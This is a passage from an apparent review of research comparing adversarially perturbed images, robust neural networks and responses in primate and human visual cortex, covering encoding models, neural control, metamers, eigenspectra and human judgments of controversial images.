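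Functional MRI measures blood flow, and each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons. In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three volunteers, including a member of the research team. The images were 40 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly with over 99% confidence, along with two altered versions of each. One version had added noise that made AlexNet misclassify the photograph. The other looked like a meaningless pattern to people, but AlexNet assigned it to the photograph's category with over 99% confidence.

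Like Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They correlated the table of differences for the original photographs with the table for each altered set. In V1, V2, V3, V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, the noisy photographs matched the originals much better than the meaningless patterns did, which agrees with what people see.

AlexNet's output shows the opposite order, since it gives the meaningless patterns the right category and the noisy photographs a wrong one. Yet the last of its eight layers was the only one in which the meaningless patterns matched the originals better than the noisy photographs did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that brain activity agrees with perception, but that activity inside AlexNet does not agree with its output.

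The evidence that the brain is more stable is weaker than this contrast implies. A noisy photograph resembles its original both pixel by pixel and to human viewers, while the meaningless pattern resembles it in neither way. V1 could therefore produce the observed result by responding to pixel similarity alone. The two kinds of altered image also fell in nearly the same order in AlexNet's inner layers as in the brain. A small shift towards a category boundary may change AlexNet's answer while barely altering the table of differences, and the method could miss a similar shift in the brain.

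The researchers also fitted encoding models from AlexNet's layers to the scans, using only the original photographs. Of 120 such models, 113 predicted responses to the noisy photographs better than chance, but only 9 did so for the meaningless patterns. The mapping from network to brain therefore mostly failed on images that did not stay close to a photograph.

None of this tests perturbations that people cannot see. Zhang and colleagues used visible noise in the scanner because they reasoned that an invisible change would amount to showing the same picture twice. The monkey recordings suggest that an invisible change can still alter neural responses, at least when it is designed to affect particular IT sites, but scans pool so many neurons that they might not detect the difference.

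## Can a network predict neurons accurately and still rely on the wrong features?

Researchers usually score encoding models on photographs, where many features occur together. An animal's face usually comes with fur, for example. The responses of a neuron that detects the outline of a face and a network unit that detects fur may therefore rise and fall together over thousands of photographs, so the regression gives the fur unit a large weight. The resulting model predicts the neuron well but is wrong about what drives it. To discover the error, an experimenter would have to change the outline or the fur without changing the other, because one rarely changes without the other in ordinary photographs.

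Several groups have tested networks on images computed from the networks themselves. Networks with nearly equal scores on photographs scored very differently on these images, and robust networks usually did better than standard ones.

### Small perturbations to encoding models

Fitting a network to brain data could in principle make it more stable, if the regression gave little weight to the features that make the network easy to fool. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested this on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. They used scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs and focused on three regions of high-level visual cortex. One responds mainly to faces (the fusiform face area, or FFA), one to bodies and one to scenes.

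Encoding models were built from 14 networks, of which eight were convolutional, three were transformers and three had learned from images paired with text. The regression was fitted on 485 photographs and tested on the other 515. The comparison models used versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of increasing size.

The attacks targeted the predicted brain response instead of the network's choice of category. For each voxel (a small block of tissue in the scan), a program changed the photograph to push the prediction as far up or down as possible. Most analyses used perturbations with an L2 size of 5. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about 3.3 steps out of 255. Judging by the detection experiments described earlier, this is probably near the limit of what people can see.

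The models were still fragile after the regression. In one example, a model based on CLIP correctly predicted a strong FFA response to a photograph of a face. A barely visible perturbation moved the prediction far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. All the standard models were already highly sensitive to perturbations with an L2 size of 1. The robust networks predicted the brain responses about as well as the standard ones, but their predictions were much more stable.

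McNeal and Ratan Murty also found that sensitivity distinguishes between models better than accuracy does. After they divided all the accuracy scores by the highest one, the variance between models was only 0.001, so a typical model was within about 3% of the average. Sensitivity varied more. However, a measure can distinguish between models without having anything to do with the brain, as file size would, so sensitivity is a useful criterion only if the less sensitive models are closer to the brain.

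Their third result is stronger evidence that some of the models are wrong. A perturbation computed on one standard model had little effect on the others. To check that this was not a peculiarity of the single most harmful direction, the researchers looked at whole sets of directions. For 50 voxels, they computed the matrix J of gradients of the predicted responses, so that a small change δ to the image changes the 50 predictions by approximately

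Δr = J δ.

For each model, J gives the 50 perpendicular directions in image space that most affect its predictions. These sets of directions barely overlapped between standard models. So although the models make similar predictions for photographs, they differ in which small changes to a photograph matter, and at most one of them can be right about a given voxel.

Perturbations computed on robust networks transferred better, and the networks' sets of directions overlapped more. McNeal and Ratan Murty suggest that these shared directions may reflect what the human visual system responds to. But the publicly available robust networks they used all had the same architecture and differed only in the size of the perturbations in their adversarial training, so the directions might have overlapped because the networks were so similar.

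For the fourth result, the researchers fixed the size of the predicted effect and increased the perturbation until it reached that size. With robust networks, this took much larger perturbations, which changed the image in ways a person could interpret. Perturbations meant to raise the FFA's response made the image look more like a face, and those meant to lower it made the image look less like one. Perturbations meant to raise the scene region's response turned people into parts of the background. Perturbations computed on standard networks achieved the same predicted effect without visibly changing the image.

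Nobody scanned people while they looked at the perturbed images, so these results don't show how the brain would respond. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a change people cannot see should not alter a good model's prediction much. Guo and colleagues' finding that faint perturbations can strongly affect single IT sites in monkeys makes this assumption doubtful. If a neuron's response changes that much, a model whose prediction also changes may be correct. To find out, researchers have to record an animal's neurons while it views the images.

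### Setting a neuron's firing rate with an image

Bashivan and colleagues had used a network mainly to drive V4 sites as strongly as possible. A Harvard group led by Jacob Prince and Binxu Wang later tested models over a range of firing rates, as described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). For each neuron, they synthesised a series of images that, according to the model, should produce 11 different firing rates, some far outside the neuron's normal range. If the model relies on the right features, the recorded rate should rise steadily along the series.

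The first version of the experiment compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. The procedure took two days:

1. On the first day, they recorded responses to 800 photographs and fitted an encoding model from each network to each neural site. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.
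2. They chose the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. For each site and each model, a program followed the model's gradients to turn every photograph into a series of 11 images, with predicted responses ranging from below that of the original to above it.
3. On the next day, they showed the series to the same monkey and compared the recorded responses with the intended ones.

The average correlations between intended and recorded responses were:

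| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

Squaring these correlations shows that, in the first monkey, the robust model's intended levels account for roughly 73% of the variation in firing along a series, while the standard model's account for about 22%. But a correlation does not measure whether the neuron reached the intended rate. If firing rose by only half the planned amount at every step, the correlation would still be perfect.

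To raise a site's response, the robust model mostly strengthened the contours of a face, while the standard model mostly changed local texture such as hair and fur. The face-selective sites evidently responded more to the contours, which suggests that the standard model relied too heavily on texture. However, the researchers judged the difference between the images by eye.

The group then made controversial stimuli, here images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that the neurons fired less in response to images for which only the standard model predicted strong firing, and more in response to those for which only the robust model did. Wang concludes that the two models share the features needed for natural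 photographs, and that the predictive features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

A comparison of two networks cannot show whether adversarial training helps in general. A larger study (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) recorded from anterior IT, V4 and V3 (an area near V2) in five macaques and tested ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and transformers, some of them adversarially trained. Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images they produced looked very different. The robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently controlled firing best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The advantage of adversarial training therefore extends beyond convolutional networks and face-selective neurons.

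Gaziv and colleagues had also steered IT sites successfully, but they used only a robust network, so they could not tell whether a standard one would have failed. The Harvard comparison fills that gap by testing both kinds of network. However, it covers only the most reliable sites, and steering single sites well does not establish that robust networks are more brain-like overall.

The same pattern appears in hearing. For *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026), Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network made unrelated predictions, then played them to people in a scanner. The robust network predicted the responses to these sounds substantially better in every region of auditory cortex tested. Natural sounds had not revealed any difference between the two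 networks.

### Why accurate prediction and good control come apart

In the larger Harvard study, some models that failed to drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images made by other models would drive them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this with a simplified model in which a neuron's response is a weighted sum of image features. Their explanation depends on photographs varying much more in some directions of image space than in others. In particular, fine detail contributes little of the variance.

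Suppose that only two features matter. The first, x₁, describes coarse outlines and has a variance of 1 across photographs. The second, x₂, describes fine texture and has a variance of 0.0001. The neuron responds only to outlines, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression has arrived at the weights (1, 5):

true response = x₁

predicted response = x₁ + 5x₂.

On photographs, the model's prediction is off by 5x₂. Since x₂ has a variance of 0.0001 on these images, the error has a variance of 5² × 0.0001 = 0.0025, while the response has a variance of 1. The model therefore explains 99.75% of the variance in the response, a score that gives no reason to suspect a problem.

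Now a program uses the model to design an image that excites the neuron. The prediction rises fastest in the direction of the fitted weights, which have a length of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. A step of length 1 in that direction changes x₁ by 1/5.1 ≈ 0.2 and x₂ by 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98. The model predicts that the response will rise by 0.2 + 5 × 0.98 ≈ 5.1, but the neuron's actual response rises by only 0.2, because nearly the whole step changed texture that the neuron ignores. The standard deviation of x₂ across photographs is only 0.01, so the step also moves the image 98 standard deviations along x₂.

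The same faulty model predicts well on images designed with a better model. If a program that uses the true weights raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ alone, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1. A model can therefore predict that an image will be effective even if it can't be used to design one.

An error as large as 5 does not require an unusually bad experiment. In ordinary regression with n images, the standard error of a weight is approximately

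σ / √(n × variance of the feature),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the recordings. With 1,000 images and σ² = 1, the standard error is about 0.03 for the outline weight and 3.2 for the texture weight. An error of 5 or more in the texture weight would occur in about one fit in nine. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 would take a million images, far more than anyone can show a monkey in a day.

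The Harvard group fitted its models with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and shrinks them most for the features that vary least. In the example, a modest penalty would reduce the texture weight from 5 to about 0.05 and leave the outline weight almost unchanged. But the penalty applies to the network's features, and a network can amplify a faint pattern in the image. If it multiplies x₂ by 100, the resulting feature varies as much as the outline does, and the penalty hardly shrinks its weight. A weight of 0.05 on this feature has the same effect as a weight of 5 on the original texture. Adversarial training tends to reduce how much a network amplifies faint patterns, which may be why the robust networks gave better control.

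Recordings from earlier visual areas also suggest that neurons' responses to photographs constrain encoding models poorly. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) fitted deep encoding models to the 50 most reliable neurons in each of V1 and V4 in awake macaques. The models were most sensitive to small image changes that resembled high-frequency noise, with no clear difference between the two areas. Since V1 and V4 neurons prefer quite different patterns, this sensitivity more likely comes from the fitting than from the neurons.

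Wang and colleagues assume that a neuron's true preferences lie mainly in the directions in which photographs vary. If some neurons do respond to faint patterns that are rare in photographs, part of the weight the model gives those patterns is correct. The theory also treats the response as a single weighted sum, but a deep network is more complex than that. Researchers can still test the theory, because it specifies how the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings determine which weights are likely to be wrong. More or cleaner data should improve control, but more data may not be enough. In the simulation by Gaziv and colleagues, control remained less precise than predicted even with as many training images as ImageNet contains.

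### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Adversarial perturbations show that a network can respond differently to images that look the same to people. Networks can also do the opposite, treating images as the same when people see nothing in common between them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such images. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does.

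To make one, a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the layer's activity for the natural image and A′ its activity for the synthetic one. The network's weights stay fixed, and the program takes 24,000 steps. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched its natural image better than any of a million random pairs of natural images matched each other, and if the network gave both the same category.

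In a one-way network, if a metamer matches a photograph at one layer, it also matches at every later layer, because later layers cannot recover differences that the earlier one discarded. If people recognised objects by the same steps as the network, they should therefore name the same object in both images. The images could still look different to them, because people can notice many differences that do not affect what the object is.

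Feather and colleagues made metamers for 400 photographs and ran 12 image recognition experiments with 270 people in total. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named 89% of natural images correctly.

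The researchers first tested ten networks with standard training. People recognised metamers from the early layers, which still looked much like the original photographs, but recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise, and different participants made different mistakes. The activity produced by a metamer typically had a correlation close to 1 with that produced by its photograph, so poor matching does not explain the decline.

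Networks trained without labels failed in the same way, so the labels do not explain the failure. A preference for texture over shape, a well-known difference between networks and people, does not explain it either. Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise.

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks that the researchers first examined significantly more often than metamers from the standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not improve recognition. Metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural images. The task also had only 16 options, which makes recognition look better than it is, because people can score above chance on badly distorted pictures.

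Among 25 robust networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the metamers of one were much easier to recognise. That version blurred its feature maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns, while the other began with a simulated V1. So adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable through some effect other than resistance to attack.

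Networks that predicted neurons well did not reliably produce metamers that people could recognise. Five of the ten standard networks ranked between 1st and 59th on a benchmark of neural prediction at the time, yet people failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of all five. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues compared Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT with how well people recognised metamers from the layer that best predicted each area. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. For IT, the measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation as high as 0.92.

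Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers from a standard network's late layers, and how often they succeeded predicted well how often people did. The information a network discards therefore depends largely on the individual network, and is not just information that is unnecessary for recognising objects. Other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more easily, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

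Each person's visual system might have its own quirks, so a metamer computed for one person might look like noise to someone else. The failure seen in networks would then be a normal property of any recognition system. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that changes to training and architecture reduced the problem, so it is not inevitable. They could not compute human metamers because that requires access to the visual system's internal responses. *MAME* describes a way to search for them using people's judgments instead.

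Another possible explanation is that the brain discards less information than the networks do. It may keep both an object's identity and its position, representing them along separate directions, consistent with the "untangling" idea of DiCarlo and colleagues. A network that only has to name the object does not need to keep its position. If so, training on several tasks at once might make a network's metamers more recognisable.

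The test can rule out a model of human recognition but cannot confirm one. A program that merely copied its input would pass without recognising anything, because its only metamers would be near-copies of the photograph.

Feather's metamers match the activity of a network layer before any fitting to the brain. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies metamers to encoding models fitted to the Natural Scenes Dataset. It creates images that leave the predicted brain responses nearly unchanged for every model in one architecture family, then tests whether the predictions of other families also stay the same. This tests more directly whether a fitted model has the right features, because features that the regression ignores can no longer affect the result.

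### Predicting the network from the brain

An ordinary encoding model can score well even if most of the network has no counterpart in the brain. Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 units behave exactly like IT neurons and the other 900 respond to patterns that IT neurons do not respond to. With enough data, the regression can give the 900 units a weight of zero and predict IT perfectly. A network with only the 100 IT-like units would get the same score.

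Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore reversed the regression, using the responses of macaque IT neurons to predict each network unit's activity. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

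The networks predicted IT about as well as in earlier studies, with the better ones explaining around 50% of the variance. But many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the IT recordings. Muzellec and Kar call these units "unique" and the predictable ones "common".

The asymmetry could have been an artefact of recording from only a small fraction of IT, since a network unit might have a perfect counterpart among the neurons that were not recorded. To check, the researchers used one monkey's IT to predict another's, then reversed the direction. The predictions were about equally accurate both ways, so recording from a limited number of neurons does not always produce an asymmetry.

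This control makes a real mismatch more likely but does not rule out a sampling problem. Two small samples of IT neurons may predict each other because both capture the most common kinds of response, and both may miss rarer kinds that some network units share. Muzellec and Kar also found that the number of dimensions in a network's features affects its reverse score. A layer with very varied features is harder to reconstruct from a limited set of neurons, even if IT as a whole contains all those features.

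*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that, across different categories of object, the network units that IT predicted best accounted for how well people and monkeys told objects apart better than the worst-predicted units did. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour. The units without a match in IT are therefore less useful for explaining what primates see, even if the electrodes missed a counterpart for a few of them.

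## Does training on perturbed images make networks more like the brain?

Robust networks did better than standard ones in several of the experiments described so far. They gave more precise control over monkey neurons, people recognised their metamers more often, and perturbations computed on them changed what people reported seeing. One possible reason is that primate vision evolved or developed under a pressure similar to adversarial training, to keep responses nearly the same when the image hardly changes. If so, robust networks should also resemble the brain in ways that nobody trained them to. They do in V1, but the evidence is much weaker for V4, IT and people's judgments of what a picture shows.

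### What the training costs

The hypothesis is about the outcome of learning, because no animal is known to learn by adversarial training. To do so, an animal would have to work out how the light at each point on its retina affects its errors, see the same scene again with the small change that most increases those errors, and then receive the correct label.

The method is also expensive. Each step of an attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so the three-step attacks used to train the four networks that Reznik and colleagues tested make training roughly four times as costly. Accuracy on normal images falls too. Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, list these figures for ResNet-50:

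| Training | Normal ImageNet photographs classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.4% |
| Adversarial, L∞ size 4/255 | 62.8% |
| Adversarial, L2 size 3 | 58.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ size 8/255 | 48.3% |

People recognise normal photographs well and also withstand small perturbations, so whatever stabilises human vision does not seem to have this cost.

### The eigenspectrum

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. They started from a theory that links a system's stability to how its activity spreads over many dimensions.

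Suppose an experimenter records many neurons while an animal looks at thousands of photographs. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances in decreasing order, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, are the eigenspectrum. In visual cortex they roughly follow a power law,

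λₙ ∝ n^(−α),

where α is the decay exponent. If α is 1, the 1,000th component has a thousandth of the variance of the first. If α is 0.5, it has about a thirtieth.

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found an exponent of about 1 in mouse V1. They also proved that if the variances fell more slowly, small changes in the image could dominate the activity, because later components tend to encode finer detail. For example, as an image changes gradually, one component of the activity might rise and fall once, with a variance of 1, while another rises and falls 100 times, with a variance of 0.01. A component's response to a small change is proportional to its number of cycles times the square root of its variance, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the coarse component and 100 × 0.1 = 10 for the fine one. The fine component therefore responds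 ten times as strongly, even though it accounts for only about 1% of the total variance.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the exponent. If the images vary in d independent ways, the nth component goes through roughly n^(1/d) cycles. The squared response to a small change, added over all components, is then proportional to

Σ n^(2/d) λₙ = Σ n^(2/d − α).

As the number of components grows, this sum stays finite only if the exponent α is greater than 1 + 2/d, where d is the number of dimensions along which the images vary. Photographs have a large d, so their limit is close to 1. Simpler sets of images have a higher limit, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed that they produce larger exponents in mice. A network has a finite number of units, so its sum is always finite, and an exponent below 1 means only that the network is likely to be very sensitive.

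Slow decay also has an advantage, since activity spread over more dimensions can carry more information. An exponent just above the limit would make the code about as detailed as it can be while remaining stable.

Kong and colleagues also found an exponent of about 1 in macaque V1, though from only 166 neurons, compared with about 10,000 in the mouse data. Robust versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 had higher exponents across their layers than the standard versions, as the theory predicts, but these were still far below 1. Across 40 networks, the exponent was only weakly related to accuracy under attack (r = 0.362), and this relation did not hold when the researchers used a different regression method to choose the layer.

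A more direct test is to change the spectrum itself. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) describes a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained with a penalty when the spectrum's exponent departed from 1. It became significantly more robust than the same network without the penalty, even though its training included no attacked images, but its robustness was far below the best available at the time.

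*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that two exponents describe the spectrum of mouse V1 responses better than one, and that the later components shrink faster than Stringer estimated. If macaque V1 is similar, robust networks are further from it than they seemed in 2022. Artificial networks can also have two-part spectra, and *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) attributes the weak robustness of ordinarily trained networks to slow decay in the second part.

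The exponent also doesn't describe what the components encode, so two networks could have identical spectra and respond to quite different features. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) separated the two influences on an encoding model's error, which are how fast the network's variances decay and how well its components line up with the neural responses. Adversarial training improved the alignment with early visual cortex, so faster decay does not fully explain its benefit there.

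### Coarser features and a better fit to V1

Since late components encode fine detail, Kong and colleagues expected standard networks to contain too many units that prefer high spatial frequencies, meaning closely spaced stripes. They showed each network striped patches with ten spacings, ten angles and ten stripe positions, and recorded which spacing most excited each unit in the layer that best predicted V1. They then compared the results with published measurements of macaque V1 neurons that serve the centre of gaze.

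Few of those neurons prefer the finest stripes, about 9 cycles per degree, but many units in standard networks do. Robust networks had fewer such units, though still many, and more units that preferred about 3 cycles per degree. On a scale where higher means more similar to V1, the score rose from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. These gains are small, since repeating the simulated experiment moved the scores by a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

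Kong and colleagues suggest that the visual system becomes stable partly by ignoring high spatial frequencies. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested whole networks, adding noise at selected spatial frequencies to find which ones people and networks need to recognise objects. People relied on a band one octave wide, in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, and adversarial training widened it further. The training can therefore shift early units' preferences towards V1 while making the whole network less like a person.

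The improved fit to recorded V1 neurons is better established. Kong and colleagues found that both robust networks predicted the 166 neurons better than their standard versions did, and that across the 40 networks, accuracy under attack correlated with the fit to V1 (r = 0.772). Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, found the same advantage for a robust AlexNet in recordings from 102 V1 and 103 V2 neurons.

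Robustness is related to brain similarity mostly in the early visual areas. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 networks with perturbations of up to 1/255 and compared their robust accuracy with their scores on 106 Brain-Score tests. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. Scores on tests of V1 and V2 responses to textures were among those that correlated closely with robust accuracy, but the more robust networks tended to score lower on many tests of human-like behaviour.

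Networks can also fit V1 well without adversarial training. Yerxa and colleagues trained a three-stage network on short artificial films made from photographs. Each stage learned separately, without labels, to respond similarly to neighbouring frames and differently to different films. The network predicted V1, V2 and V4 about as well as the robust AlexNet did, and a classifier built on its second stage made choices and errors more like people's. Hand-designed filters predicted V1 much better than any of the trained networks. The fit to V1 is therefore weak evidence that the brain learned through anything like adversarial training.

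### Straighter paths for natural films

Toosi and Issa looked for a similarity with no obvious connection to attacks. If each frame of a film is a point in some representation, such as pixel values or the activity of a layer, the whole film traces a path. The curvature of the path at frame t is the angle between one step and the next:

c_t = arccos[ (r_t − r_{t−1}) · (r_{t+1} − r_t) / ( ‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖ ‖r_{t+1} − r_t‖ ) ].

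For example, when a bright dot moves across a row of three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the angle between the two steps is 120 degrees. A representation of only the dot's position would go through 1, 2 and 3, a straight line with an angle of zero. Straight paths are useful because a system can predict the next frame by continuing the line.

Earlier experiments had estimated that the paths of natural films are about 10 degrees straighter in macaque V1 than in pixel values, and about 30 degrees straighter in human perception. Standard networks showed almost no straightening. Toosi and Issa measured straightening for 11 short films in versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. On average, the standard network made the paths about 4 degrees more curved than in pixel values, while a network adversarially trained with an L2 size of 3 made them about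 16 degrees straighter. The adversarially trained network's path was straighter than the standard network's for every film, although for three films it was still more curved than in pixel values. In the layers where the adversarially trained network's straightening peaked, it came close to the human estimate.

Neither kind of network had seen a film in training, so nobody built this similarity in. But training with random noise added to the images had the same effect and also improved the fit to V1. Straightening predicted a layer's fit to V1 better than the network's robustness did, which suggests that resistance to the worst perturbation is not what makes a network resemble V1. The noise-trained network that fitted V1 best was very poor at recognising objects, classifying only 24% of normal photographs correctly.

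The robust networks lost their advantage further along the ventral stream. Their fit declined from V1 to IT, and Toosi and Issa attribute this partly to the networks' lower accuracy at recognising objects.

### Decisions compared image by image

An encoding model can obtain a good fit to IT from features that play little part in recognising objects. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore compared only the activity that separates one category from another. For a pair of categories such as cars and boats, their method works as follows:

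1. Take the responses of one monkey's neurons, or of a network's second-to-last layer, and reduce them to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the weighted sum that best separates cars from boats. Its value for an image is the decision variable, which shows how strongly the activity favours "car" over "boat".
3. Do the same for a second monkey or network.
4. Correlate the two sets of decision variables separately within the cars and within the boats, and average the results over all pairs of categories.

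The correlation is high if two observers find the same cars boat-like and low if they find different cars boat-like, even if both classify every car correctly. Because step 4 stays within one category, accuracy alone does not produce a high score. Unlike neural predictivity, the method never fits the network to the neurons, since each weighted sum depends only on one observer's activity and the correct labels.

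Noisy recordings would lower the correlation between observers. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves, then divided the average correlation between observers by the average correlation between halves of the same observer. For example, a correlation of 0.24 between observers and 0.8 between halves would give a corrected value of 0.3.

The data were responses to 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, from about 100 V4 and IT neurons in each of two macaques. The average correlations were:

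| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The image directions that McNeal and Ratan Murty found to be common to robust networks may therefore reflect a solution that the networks share but the brain does not use.

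With only two monkeys, 0.57 is a rough estimate of how similar macaques are in general. The choice of layer may also matter, because a network's second-to-last layer may not be the best match for a mixture of V4 and IT neurons. But these limitations apply equally to standard and robust networks, so they do not easily explain why adversarial training brought no improvement.

### Images that make two networks disagree

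Accurate networks agree on most ordinary photographs, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created images on which they disagree. In the simplest version of their method, a program looks for an image x that maximises

min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) },

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to category a. The score is high only if A confidently sees a 7, say, and B confidently sees a 3. A person cannot agree with both, so at least one network must be wrong. An ordinary attack has to assume that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, but this method needs no such assumption, because people judge the finished image.

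Golan and colleagues tested nine models that classify handwritten digits with 30 people, and seven that classify CIFAR-10 images with 60 people. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present, and their ratings were correlated with each model's. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks came second to a hybrid model that learns what images look like as well as how to label them. On digits, the better of two adversarially trained networks came fourth, behind three models that could also reconstruct digits or estimate how typical an image was. No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

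Reznik and colleagues note in their summary of this work that when a robust network disagreed with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust network. When two robust networks disagreed, the image often did not look like any recognizable object. A person's answer to such an image is weak evidence of where they place the boundary between two kinds of object.

### Robust networks and people on 1,008 generated images

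Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in November 2026 by searching only among images that contain object-like forms. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of categories into a picture. An evolutionary search varied these inputs for up to 500 rounds, each time keeping those that made two robust networks disagree most. The search used no gradients, so it could not have been affected by gradient masking, in which a network seems robust because its gradients are a poor guide for an attack.

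The four target networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained with an L∞ perturbation size of 4/255. The researchers used eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. They kept three images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, for a total of 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3).

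Sixty people each judged 168 of the images without a time limit, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two networks' categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers also tested 17 other highly ranked robust networks that had played no part in making the images. This is how often each predictor matched a participant's choice:

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
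| --- | --- | --- |
| Four target networks | Those designed to make that network disagree with another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Four target networks | Those designed for pairs of the other three networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

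The target networks did no better on the clearest images. When all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks matched it 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a participant was certain, the networks matched that person's answer 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among other people was right about 93% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks had a weak relation with people and the transformers had no reliable one.

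Some of this follows from the design. The two target networks disagree about every image, so each choice a person makes matches one of them and contradicts the other. The average over the four networks therefore has to be about 50%. But one network could have scored far above 50% while the others fell below it. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences came from one of the four networks, with as much random variation as real people show. That network agreed with the simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of its own target images. With real participants, none of the four networks scored much higher than the others.

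The near-chance scores thus show that none of the four networks has the same category boundaries as people. However, these scores exaggerate the typical difference because the search targeted each network's own peculiarities. The 17 other networks give a fairer estimate. All agreed with people more often than chance, with scores from 60.7% to 73.2%, but far less often than people agreed with each other. More robust networks were not reliably more likely to agree with people, though a modest trend would be hard to detect with only 17 networks.

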